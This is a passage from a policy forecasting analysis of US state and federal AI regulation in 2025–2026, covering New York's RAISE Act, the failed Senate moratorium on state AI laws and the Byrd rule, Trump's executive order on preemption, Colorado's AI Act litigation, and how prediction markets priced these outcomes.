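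One state is weak evidence of a new trend, and the audits have yet to begin. New York has also moved back towards stricter rules, though so far mostly through proposals. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans (New York State Senate, 2026). Another proposal, "RAISE Act 2.0", would require annual outside audits and impose fines of up to $1 million for each day of a first violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

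Hochul's position seems to have shifted. In September 2026 she suggested that New York might need a kill switch for AI (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). She later launched a state programme in which independent researchers will test AI models. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

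But in November Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' output may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, and groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She objected that the requirement would apply to artistic work and might violate free-speech protections. Its Assembly sponsor hopes to negotiate a new version next year. Hochul may welcome a stricter law on frontier models and reject a mild one on chatbots, so her tolerance for AI regulation can't be treated as fixed.

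### What the markets forecast

Manifold had questions on several of these laws in 2025. The prices below come from copies of its pages from January, June and September.

| Question | January | June | September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI safety law in California in 2025 | 51% | 47% | 52% | Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September |
| An AI safety bill in New York in 2025 | 25% | 24% | 63% | Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, with changes agreed |
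| Texas HB 1709 becomes law in 2025 | – | 3% | – | HB 1709 failed, but a narrower bill became law |
| The US or California requires licences to train large models before 2026 | 21% | 21% | 21% | No |
| California restricts the training of advanced AI before 2030 | 18% | 18% | 18% | Open |

The California question had ten traders in January and thirteen in September, so its steady price probably reflects lack of interest more than the bill's prospects. A price of 52% looks low for September, when Newsom signed about 85% of the bills he received and his office was helping to shape this one. The New York price did respond to events, rising from 24% in June, the month the legislature passed the RAISE Act, to 63% in September, when only Hochul's decision remained.

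The questions on passage did not measure how strong a law would be. The California question would have resolved "yes" for a new bill as strict as SB 1047 or for one with a single reporting requirement. A forecast of 51% could therefore have reflected an expectation of a strong law, a weak one or either. Mowshowitz's rule for SB 1047 came closer because it would have excluded a gutted version, but it set only a low minimum.

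The question on restricting training was more relevant, since SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began. Its probability was 18% in all three months and in Manifold's copy from February 2026. In that time, California enacted its first frontier model law, which contained no such restriction. The simpler explanation for the unchanged figure is that nobody was updating it, though traders could have decided that the news cancelled out. The question also has a 2030 deadline, so subtracting its 18% from the 2025 question's 52% would not give the chance of a weak law.

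Some analysts anticipated the weakening. In June 2025, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted lobbying on the scale of the SB 1047 campaign and said Hochul might trade her signature for different language, but it gave no probability. A number would have been useful because New York's procedure made a weakened law so plausible. Suppose a trader accepted the market's September estimate of a 63% chance that Hochul would sign, and thought that if she did, there was a 75% chance of major changes. The June text would then have had a 0.63 × 0.25 ≈ 16% chance of becoming lasting law. That is an 84% chance of failure on the broad definition, more than twice the 37% the market implied.

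A platform could ask traders to forecast whether a bill will be weakened, as well as whether it will be signed, by splitting the question into a veto, a signature without major changes and a signature with them. The question's creator would have to define "major", most easily by choosing provisions that anyone can check, such as whether the law requires audits or what its highest penalty is.

### The two Texas bills

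It can be unclear when a weakened bill is still the same bill, as happened in Texas. House Bill 1709, like Colorado's 2024 act, would have put broad duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people. It did not pass. Its author introduced a narrower bill, HB 149, which mainly prohibits building AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating intentionally, and restricts some government uses. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither bill was about frontier models.

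Manifold's question was "Will Texas HB 1709 / TRAIGA (regulating AI) become law in 2025?" TRAIGA stands for the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which is also the name of HB 149, a bill that did become law that year. The 3% forecast was therefore very accurate if the question is judged by bill number, but badly wrong if it is judged by name.

The low price suggests that traders judged the question by bill number. The legislature's regular session ended on 2 June, so HB 1709 had practically no chance left that month, while HB 149 had already passed. A test of substance, like Mowshowitz's for SB 1047, would probably also give "no", because HB 149 dropped most of the duties that had defined HB 1709. Supporters of those duties had lost, but a company that read 3% as the chance of Texas regulating AI at all would have been unprepared for the law that Abbott signed.

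## The 2025 attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws

While legislators in Texas and New York were finishing their AI bills in the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to make such laws unenforceable for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium from President Trump's tax and spending bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many people had forecast that it would fail, but most expected the Byrd rule to stop it. The moratorium passed that test and failed because a few Republican senators opposed it.

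### The House ban and the Byrd rule

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the clause, which barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. It still allowed general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Congress has often replaced state laws with a national standard, but Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* noted that Congress had never really displaced state laws without passing a federal rule in their place. The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

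Putting the ban in a budget bill meant that it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but it also brought in the Byrd rule. RobertM (2025), in *Briefly analyzing the 10-year moratorium amendment*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 May, gives the six grounds on which a provision counts as "extraneous" to a budget bill. In plain terms, they are:

1. It does not change federal spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
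2. It raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has not met its budget instructions.
3. It lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
4. It changes spending or revenue, but only as a side effect of a policy that is not about the budget.
5. It would increase the deficit in a year beyond the period that the bill covers.
6. It recommends changes to Social Security.

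Any one of these is enough. RobertM thought that the House ban fell under the first and the fourth. The same section of the bill gave the government $500 million to modernise its computer systems, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the section would cost exactly $500 million, so the ban added nothing to the estimated cost. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) found it absurd to treat a decade of preemption as a necessary condition of buying the Commerce Department new software.

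The Senate applies the rule in two steps. Before the bill reaches the floor, the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who advises on Senate procedure, reviews it with Senate staff in a process called the "Byrd bath". If a provision looks extraneous, its drafters can rewrite it or drop it. On the floor, any senator can raise a point of order against any remaining text, even a single word. The presiding officer rules on the objection and has, as far as RobertM could tell, always followed the parliamentarian's advice. Waiving the rule or overturning the presiding officer's ruling takes 60 votes.

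Past challenges suggested that the rule would be hard to overcome. Senators had raised about 85 such points of order since 1985, and 73 of them (86%) succeeded. Since 2000, only one challenged provision had survived. Senators had tried 69 times to waive the rule and failed 60 times. A majority could in theory ignore the parliamentarian, but the Institute for Law & AI pointed to two cases in which Democratic majorities had accepted rulings against them.

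However, 86% was not the chance that the rule would stop the moratorium, because senators usually raise a point of order when they expect to win it, and the count leaves out provisions that drafters fixed in time. The figure is a fair guide to what happens once the parliamentarian considers a text extraneous, but it does little to predict how she will judge a text that hasn't been written yet.

RobertM's forecast had a related weakness. He thought the Byrd bath would "pretty likely" remove the ban and that, if it didn't, a point of order would still quite likely succeed. If those phrases mean 70% and 80%, the ban would have a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of surviving both steps. But the parliamentarian's opinion largely decides both, so a provision that she has cleared in the bath is unlikely to be struck out on the floor. If the chance of a successful point of order falls to 15% after she clears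 the ban, its chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 26%. RobertM did say that surviving the bath would be "a bit of evidence" in the ban's favour, but that probably understated how much it would help.

### Cruz's rewrite and the ruling

On 5 June Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released the version that made broadband grants conditional on states not regulating AI. This addressed the first of the six grounds directly, because a condition on a grant changes the terms on which the government spends money. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) later credited the link to spending with helping the provision get a favourable ruling.

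Weil told the newsletter Transformer, for *The moratorium fight continues*, that the case against the rewrite was no longer a "slam dunk". But he called the new money a "fig leaf" and said the parliamentarian would probably still rule the text extraneous. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who had promised to raise a point of order against the House text, noticed that the draft still contained the original ban alongside the new condition.

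On 21 June the parliamentarian ruled that the provision complied, so it did not need a 60-vote majority (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium*, 2025). Jason Van Beek, a former senior Senate aide who was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that he had never seen anything like it in his Senate career. A tech lobbyist who also opposed the moratorium said that "shocking would be an understatement".

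The Senate parliamentarian then reopened the question and approved the provision again by 27 June, provided that its conditions applied only to the bill's new $500 million, not to the $42 billion already in the broadband programme, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Traders had argued over the same distinction when they asked what would count as a ban.

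Even after this, the Byrd rule remained a possible obstacle. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, found two possible violations in the text as it stood on the afternoon of 30 June, one of them about the older broadband money. The parliamentarian had apparently ruled on neither. After 21 June, a forecaster should have sharply raised their estimate of the moratorium's chances, but still allowed for the possibility that the Byrd rule would block it.

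### Four Republican votes

With the 60-vote requirement gone, the moratorium would survive unless the Senate passed an amendment to remove it. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the amendment, four Republican votes would be enough to pass it. Three would produce a 50-50 tie, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it.

By late June, opponents were close to that number. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had written to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to take the moratorium out, and Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly signed the letter too. Obsolete reported that Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had concerns. Some of these Republicans didn't want to do large technology companies a favour, while others objected to Congress overriding the states. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, according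 to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy.

Opponents feared that even if they won that vote, Thune would put the moratorium back through a "wraparound" amendment, a package of the majority's priorities that often passes on party lines.

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to add exemptions meant to protect state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics expected companies to use that phrase to challenge the laws in court.

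Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn withdrew from the compromise less than 24 hours later. In a speech on the Senate floor, she listed the online safety and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had acted instead. She joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering the amendment to remove the moratorium. If Hawley and Paul held firm, four Republicans now opposed the moratorium.

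Accounts of the count that night differed. The reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium after Blackburn withdrew, in which case one more would have defeated Cruz. The conservative lawyer Mike Davis replied that there were more than three. Early on 1 July the amendment passed by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting against it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed the bill the next day.

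### What forecasters expected at the time

Four forecasting questions covered the moratorium directly:

| Question | Opened | Participants | Last known forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, July 2025 deadline | Unknown | 61 | Resolved "no" on 16 July |
| Manifold, ten-year moratorium | Unknown | 100 | 1% |
| Good Judgment Open, any moratorium in a budget bill | 6 June 2025 | Unknown | 3% |
| Metaculus, five years or more | 30 June 2025 | 19 | 0.1% |

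These last forecasts almost certainly date from after the vote, so they aren't evidence of foresight. Even after the vote, the 3% on Good Judgment Open wasn't clearly too high, because that question stayed open until the end of 2025 and a second budget bill could still have changed the answer to "yes". The Metaculus question's score wouldn't help much either, because the site set the scoring time at 4 July, three days after the Senate vote, when forecasters could learn the result from the news.

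We don't know the prices from late May, the days after 21 June or the night of 29 June, which are the ones that would matter. The change after the ruling would have been especially informative. Suppose one trader gives the moratorium a 20% chance of surviving the Byrd rule and a 50% chance of becoming law if it does, while another puts these chances at 50% and 20%. In early June, both would pay 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium becomes law. After the ruling, the first should pay 50 cents and the second only 20.

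Without those prices, the best evidence is what people said on known dates. In *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported "long odds" in the Senate and quoted the Texas Republican John Cornyn, who thought the ban was unlikely to get past the Byrd rule. A Republican staffer disagreed, arguing to Axios (2025) that few senators had come out against the provision and that senators cared more about other parts of the bill. IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* reported Vance's doubts. The editor of Transformer admitted in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* that when Blackburn made her deal, he treated it as one more defeat for AI safety advocates.

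| Date in 2025 | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Cornyn | Unlikely to get past the Byrd rule | Cruz rewrote the text before a ruling |
| 27 May | Republican staffer, in Axios | A solid chance in the Senate, and the Byrd rule may not stop it | Right about the rule, wrong about the Senate |
| 28 May | RobertM | The Byrd bath will probably remove it | It survived after a rewrite |
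| 6 June | Weil, in Transformer | The parliamentarian will probably reject the rewrite | She accepted it |
| Between 5 and 21 June | Vance | It won't be in the final bill | Right |
| 29–30 June | Editor of Transformer | Opponents have lost | They won within 24 hours |

These quoted forecasts are not a fair sample of opinion, since journalists choose whom to quote. Among the people quoted, the specialists who explained their reasoning in most detail were wrong about the rewritten text, and the anonymous staffer was right about the rule. Vance gave the best forecast of the final outcome, though the brief report of his remark does not include his reasons. As vice president, he was better placed than most traders to know what Republican senators thought.

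After the deal, it was an understandable mistake to think the moratorium's opponents had already lost, because Blackburn, the senator leading the Republican resistance, had sided with Cruz. But the deal had to hold through a long night of voting, the text might have violated the Byrd rule, and the bill had to go back to the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene had said she would vote against it if it contained the moratorium. Greene alone probably couldn't have stopped it. If she had switched in the final House vote, the bill would still have passed by 217 to 215, but a second switch would have produced a tie and defeated it. If each of these three obstacles had an 80% chance of going Cruz's way, independently of the others, the moratorium's overall chance was about 51%.

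### The right outcome and the wrong veto point

On Manifold's July market, one trader who bet 400 units of the site's play money on "no" argued that people betting "yes" had not understood the Byrd rule. He thought the question was whether the Senate would "effectively end the filibuster" to pass the moratorium. Another trader thought Republicans were more likely to win over enough Democrats, though this was still unlikely. Like many forecasts built from stages, theirs left out a possible route to passage, which was for Cruz to rewrite the provision so that it needed neither Democratic votes nor an end to the filibuster.

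These traders won their bets, but the Byrd rule did not defeat the moratorium. The Brier score depends only on the probability and the outcome, so a 5% forecast that the moratorium would become law scores an excellent 0.0025, whatever the reasoning behind it. If the same forecaster had also given the rewritten text a 20% chance of satisfying the Byrd rule, they would have scored a very poor 0.64 on that question.

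The traders who relied on the rule were still partly right. Because of it, Cruz replaced a nationwide ban with a condition on grants, and the parliamentarian's second ruling was meant to limit that condition to a small part of the money. The rule weakened the moratorium but didn't stop it, and the weakening may have made it easier for supporters to give up.

Better evidence about the Senate vote was already public in late May. Hawley and Blackburn had both expressed reservations by 27 May, before Cruz rewrote the provision, and the House's one-vote margin showed how few Republicans its leaders could lose. A forecaster who expected the Byrd rule to end the matter had little reason to count those senators. An advocate with the same expectation might have spent the month on procedural arguments instead of on Tennessee, Blackburn's state. RobertM, for instance, thought the most effective thing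 people could do was urge senators to raise a point of order.

### Two readings of the 99–1 vote

Taken at face value, the vote means almost no senators wanted the moratorium. On this reading, support had always been weak, and once Blackburn withdrew and defeat looked likely, senators abandoned a measure that governors and voters in their own states disliked.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute and one of the moratorium's most vocal supporters, gave a different explanation. He said Republican leaders staged the vote to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. According to him, they wanted a result of 100 to 0 so that everyone would understand it was not a real count of senators' views, but Tillis's vote prevented that. Chilson called the outcome a very close win for the moratorium's opponents. In *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, Erwin,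 who also supported the moratorium, likewise attributed the margin to an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill.

Both men wanted Congress to try again, so they had a reason to make the defeat look narrow. But the other evidence mostly supports them. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so not everyone who voted for the amendment opposed the moratorium. The day before, he had needed only to keep Blackburn's support and avoid further losses. The Markup also attributed the defeat to a small Republican rebellion and united Democratic opposition. Some of the moratorium's opponents accepted Chilson's account. Zvi Mowshowitz first described a collapse of support in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, then revised the post after reading Chilson. In *AI #123* he wrote that the moratorium had come "dangerously close to passing". T_W's Effective Altruism Forum post *Senate Strikes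 Potential AI Moratorium* took the 99 votes as a strong signal but suggested that the five-year version might have passed narrowly in slightly different circumstances.

The two readings overlap because leaders stage a unanimous vote only when they expect to lose. Before the roll call, some supporters must have given up or some undecided senators must have turned against the moratorium. The vote is therefore good evidence that opponents had a majority by the early hours of 1 July, but weak evidence of how large that majority would have been if senators had all voted according to their real views.

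Bayes' rule shows roughly how weakly the 99 to 1 vote supports the view that nearly all senators opposed the moratorium. Suppose a forecaster thought beforehand that, if the moratorium lost, there was a 30% chance that nearly all senators really opposed it and a 70% chance that only a narrow majority did. A lopsided vote is 95% likely in the first case. It might still be 60% likely in the second, because leaders often prefer not to put their members on record for a lost cause. Seeing the 99 to 1 vote should then raise the forecaster's probability of near-total opposition only from 30% to about 40%.

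The two readings of the vote lead to similar forecasts for an ordinary bill but very different ones for a budget bill. A forecaster who sees the vote as a collapse in support should give a similar moratorium a very low chance in any kind of bill until many senators publicly change their minds. On Chilson's reading, the chance depends much more on the type of bill. A new budget bill would again need only a simple majority, so two or three senators could decide the result. Erwin noted that Speaker Mike Johnson had announced another budget bill for the autumn and perhaps a third for the spring. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes, and a close fight over 51 suggests that supporters were well short of that.

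Chilson's reading also makes the content of the next proposal more important. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections, such as a children's online safety act and a privacy framework. If she meant it, a bill that combined preemption with those protections might win her vote. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote the original ban, promised to keep working for preemption. Even after the 99 to 1 vote, traders on Eric Neyman's Manifold market put the chance of some federal preemption law by January 2027 at 38%, according to a copy from 24 November 2025. However, only six people had traded, and the question also covered much milder laws than the moratorium.

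## Attempts to override state AI laws since July 2025

Republicans in Congress tried again a few months after the Senate defeat. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* on 19 November that they were seeking support for language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

Supporters of preemption next hoped to use the annual defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so a provision attached to it doesn't need a majority of its own. But it isn't a budget bill, so ending debate on it in the Senate takes 60 votes. Preemption therefore needed Democratic support, unlike the moratorium that the Senate removed by 99 to 1 in July. The defence act that Congress passed in December did not preempt state AI laws. It covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino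 and colleagues, 2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Over the next year his administration tried to override state AI laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements, after Congress had twice declined to do so by statute.

### What the order could do

The Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law, but an executive order is only an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can override a state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and Congress has passed no AI law that does. People on both sides of the debate accept this limit. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order "can't block states". Neil Chilson, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, said the authority ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In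 Congress's Hands* (2026).

In his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump promised to work with Congress on a national standard and told officials to act against the most onerous state laws until that standard existed.

He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general did so on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*.

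Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list onerous state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use in 2025. The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, roughly the money left over once a state has paid for its networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state with an offending law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while the grant lasted, which would leave the law on the books with no effect.

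The funding threat in Trump's order is legally weaker than Cruz's version, because Congress can attach conditions to federal money much more freely than a president can. The order limits the BEAD penalty to what federal law allows. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

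A threat to withhold funds can deter legislators even if it would probably fail in court. Suppose a state expects $200 million in these funds and its legislators see a 25% chance of losing them. Passing the AI bill then has an expected cost of $50 million, before any legal fees. Legislators who care a lot about the bill will accept that cost, but lukewarm supporters may not.

Trump also gave roles to two independent regulators. He wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. This part of the order comes closest to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly impose disclosure duties. But the FCC regulates communications networks, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it any power over AI developers.

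The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed an 11 March deadline to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

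A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law. Judges don't have to agree with that reading, though a company fighting a state law could cite the statement. The FTC's argument also poses little threat to frontier model laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish and report information but don't require them to change a model's answers. Colorado had replaced the act in question seven weeks before the vote.

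On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the December order, Trump had ruled out asking Congress to override state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. The child safety exception addressed part of Senator Blackburn's objection to the 2025 moratorium, though she had wanted Congress to pass federal protections first. The framework cannot override state laws unless Congress passes legislation.

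### Colorado's replacement of its AI Act

Trump's order singled out Colorado's 2024 act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the act on 24 April 2026, the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department based its case on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rather than on preemption. It argued that the act violated this guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department (2026)). Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the judge's explanation that the Civil Rights Act gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the attorney general certifies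 its importance. He let the department join the same day. The equal protection argument would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which impose no duty to prevent discrimination.

The agreed court order of 27 April postpones enforcement of the 2024 act and of any replacement that the legislature passed that session. It also permanently bars Weiser from acting on violations committed before the order expires. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a company that violates it that month may never face a state penalty for that violation.

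The order lasts until shortly after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of Colorado's rules to make that request. The state adopted them on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), which would make the deadline 17 December. However, the rules become final only 20 days after publication, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), so xAI could argue for a deadline in January. The firm also notes that xAI may not file at all. Colorado would then presumably have to ask the court to lift the order.

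The lawsuits may have led to the act's replacement, though the timing doesn't prove it. Legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May, a week after the Justice Department joined the case, and it passed both chambers within about a week. Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026) reports a vote of 56 to 7.

But efforts to rewrite the act began long before the lawsuits. Governor Polis and the tech industry had called for changes since he signed it in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). He convened a working group in the autumn of 2025 and released a proposal in March 2026 that removed the requirements for bias audits and detailed risk-reduction plans. Local worries about business had also grown after the software company Palantir announced in February that it was moving its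 headquarters from Denver to Miami. The 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators had to finish that spring or postpone it again. Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, told Bloomberg Government that it was normal to leave a complex bill until the last two weeks of a session.

Suppose a forecaster in March gave Colorado a 75% chance of replacing the act that spring, and the suits raised this to 90%. If the suits never made a replacement less likely, then 75 of every 90 replacements would have happened without them. The chance that a replacement depended on the suits is therefore 15 in 90, or about 17%. A forecaster who thought the legislature was deadlocked in March would get a higher figure, but the working group and Polis's proposal make that view hard to defend.

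It is also unclear whether the lawsuits shaped the new act's content. The act dropped the duty of care that the Justice Department had attacked, the requirement that companies run risk management programmes, and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). But Polis had proposed a shift from audits to notices before xAI sued. The clearest effect of the litigation is the agreed order, which now also protects companies from enforcement of the new act.

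### Utah and the states that went ahead

Direct pressure on legislators is the hardest route to trace, because a sponsor can drop a bill without any official explaining why. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, withdrew his AI bill in 2026, but Keith gives no reason. He may have given way to the administration, lacked the votes or run out of time in the state's 45-day session. Without knowing which, a forecaster shouldn't count the bill as a success for Trump's order.

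The reason would also matter for Fiefia's planned second attempt. An earlier start could fix a lack of time, but opposition from Republican leaders would probably remain. He said Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory, so if pressure did stop him in 2026, it doesn't seem to have made him more cautious.

Elsewhere, several governors signed AI laws despite the order. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois enacted its frontier model law the following July. In Connecticut, a veto threat stopped a broad AI bill in 2024. The trade group CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont in May 2026 to veto the bill's successor, SB 5, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

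All three governors are Democrats, who have little reason to please Trump and may gain by defying him. The order may have had much more influence in Republican states, where legislators may depend on the president's supporters, although DeSantis insisted that Florida would keep regulating AI. Enacted laws are also a biased sample, since bill trackers don't record any bill that a legislator decides not to introduce for fear that the state will lose a grant.

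### Courts as a veto point

A court can act only if someone sues, but it can then suspend a law long before deciding whether the law is valid. A company seeking a preliminary injunction generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour suspending the law. A judge can deny the injunction because the company fails to show one of these, without settling the constitutional question.

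This is roughly what happened in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated free speech. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue after the ban passed and hadn't shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He also gave weight to the public interest and the ban's near-unanimous support in the legislature (CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). xAI appealed the same day.

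In Colorado, xAI had sued 82 days before the law's start date, and the state agreed to hold off. Colorado lost little by waiting because its legislature was about to rewrite the act, whereas Minnesota's attorney general was defending a popular new ban. The two cases suggest that a forecaster should consider when the plaintiff sued and how keen the state is to defend the law, as well as the legal arguments.

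Neither case is strong evidence about whether frontier model laws will survive. A third xAI suit, which challenges a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their generative AI systems, may be more relevant. In August 2026 it was before a federal appeals court, and the parties were still filing their arguments. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard of review to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to publish information, so a broad ruling that California's disclosure law violates free speech would help a company challenge them, while a ruling for the state would make such a challenge harder.

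A forecast of a law's survival should account for the chance that nobody sues. If a company has a 60% chance of suing and a suit has a 25% chance of suspending the law, the chance of suspension is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. The 25% is harder to estimate, because an agreement like Colorado's can suspend a law that a judge would have upheld.

### The markets on preemption

Two Manifold markets covered federal preemption after the moratorium's defeat. Very few people traded in either:

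| Date of price | Question | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Any federal law preempting state AI regulation by 3 January 2027 | 38% | 6 |
| 16 December 2025 | A moratorium on most state AI regulation in place at some point before 2030 | 34% | 5 |
| 24 March 2026 | Any federal law preempting state AI regulation by 3 January 2027 | 24% | 13 |

The first question, Eric Neyman's, fell by 14 points in four months. During that time the defence bill passed without preemption, Trump signed his order, which Neyman's rules exclude, and the White House published its framework. But most of the fall needs no news to explain it. If a law was equally likely to pass on any day before the deadline, a price of 38% with 405 days left should fall to

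1 − (1 − 0.38)^(285/405) ≈ 29%

with 285 days left. That leaves a difference of five points, which a single trader could cause in a market this small. It would be a mistake to treat it as the market's verdict on the framework.

The second market requires a much wider ban than Neyman's, covering state rules on liability and catastrophic risk. But its creator said that a lasting court ruling against state AI regulation could also count, as could executive action that costs states an average of more than $10 billion each over ten years or less (Manifold). Trump's broadband condition falls far short of that threshold, because the whole programme is worth less than a tenth of that amount per state. The market has only five traders, so its 34% is closer to a few people's guess than to a market estimate.

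### Where matters stood in December 2026

At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a law. As of 16 November, the court in Colorado had not ruled on xAI's or the Justice Department's claims.

The year-end defence bill was an obvious remaining way to preempt state AI laws. In November 2026, the push to add AI provisions to it centred on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which the leaders of both parties in the House supported (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring also named chip exports as the AI issue on which Congress might act before the new members took their seats (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

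Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, so supporters of broad preemption had a strong reason to hurry. Democrats had little to gain from a deal in December because they could negotiate from a majority a few weeks later, and Republicans still needed some of their votes to reach 60 in the Senate. The leading House bill was also moving towards floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

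At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. However, Neyman's market could resolve "yes" without a comprehensive law, because a short preemption clause in the defence bill would be enough.

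Neyman's March price predates the elections, so it isn't useful for forecasting December. Applying the same even-chance calculation to the 24% gives about 3% with 32 days left. That calculation ignores the rush of lawmaking at the end of a Congress, which could justify a higher figure, and the Democrats' reason to wait, which could justify a lower one. A 1% to 5% chance of a preemption law by 3 January 2027 seems reasonable.

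## Forecasts of binding national rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

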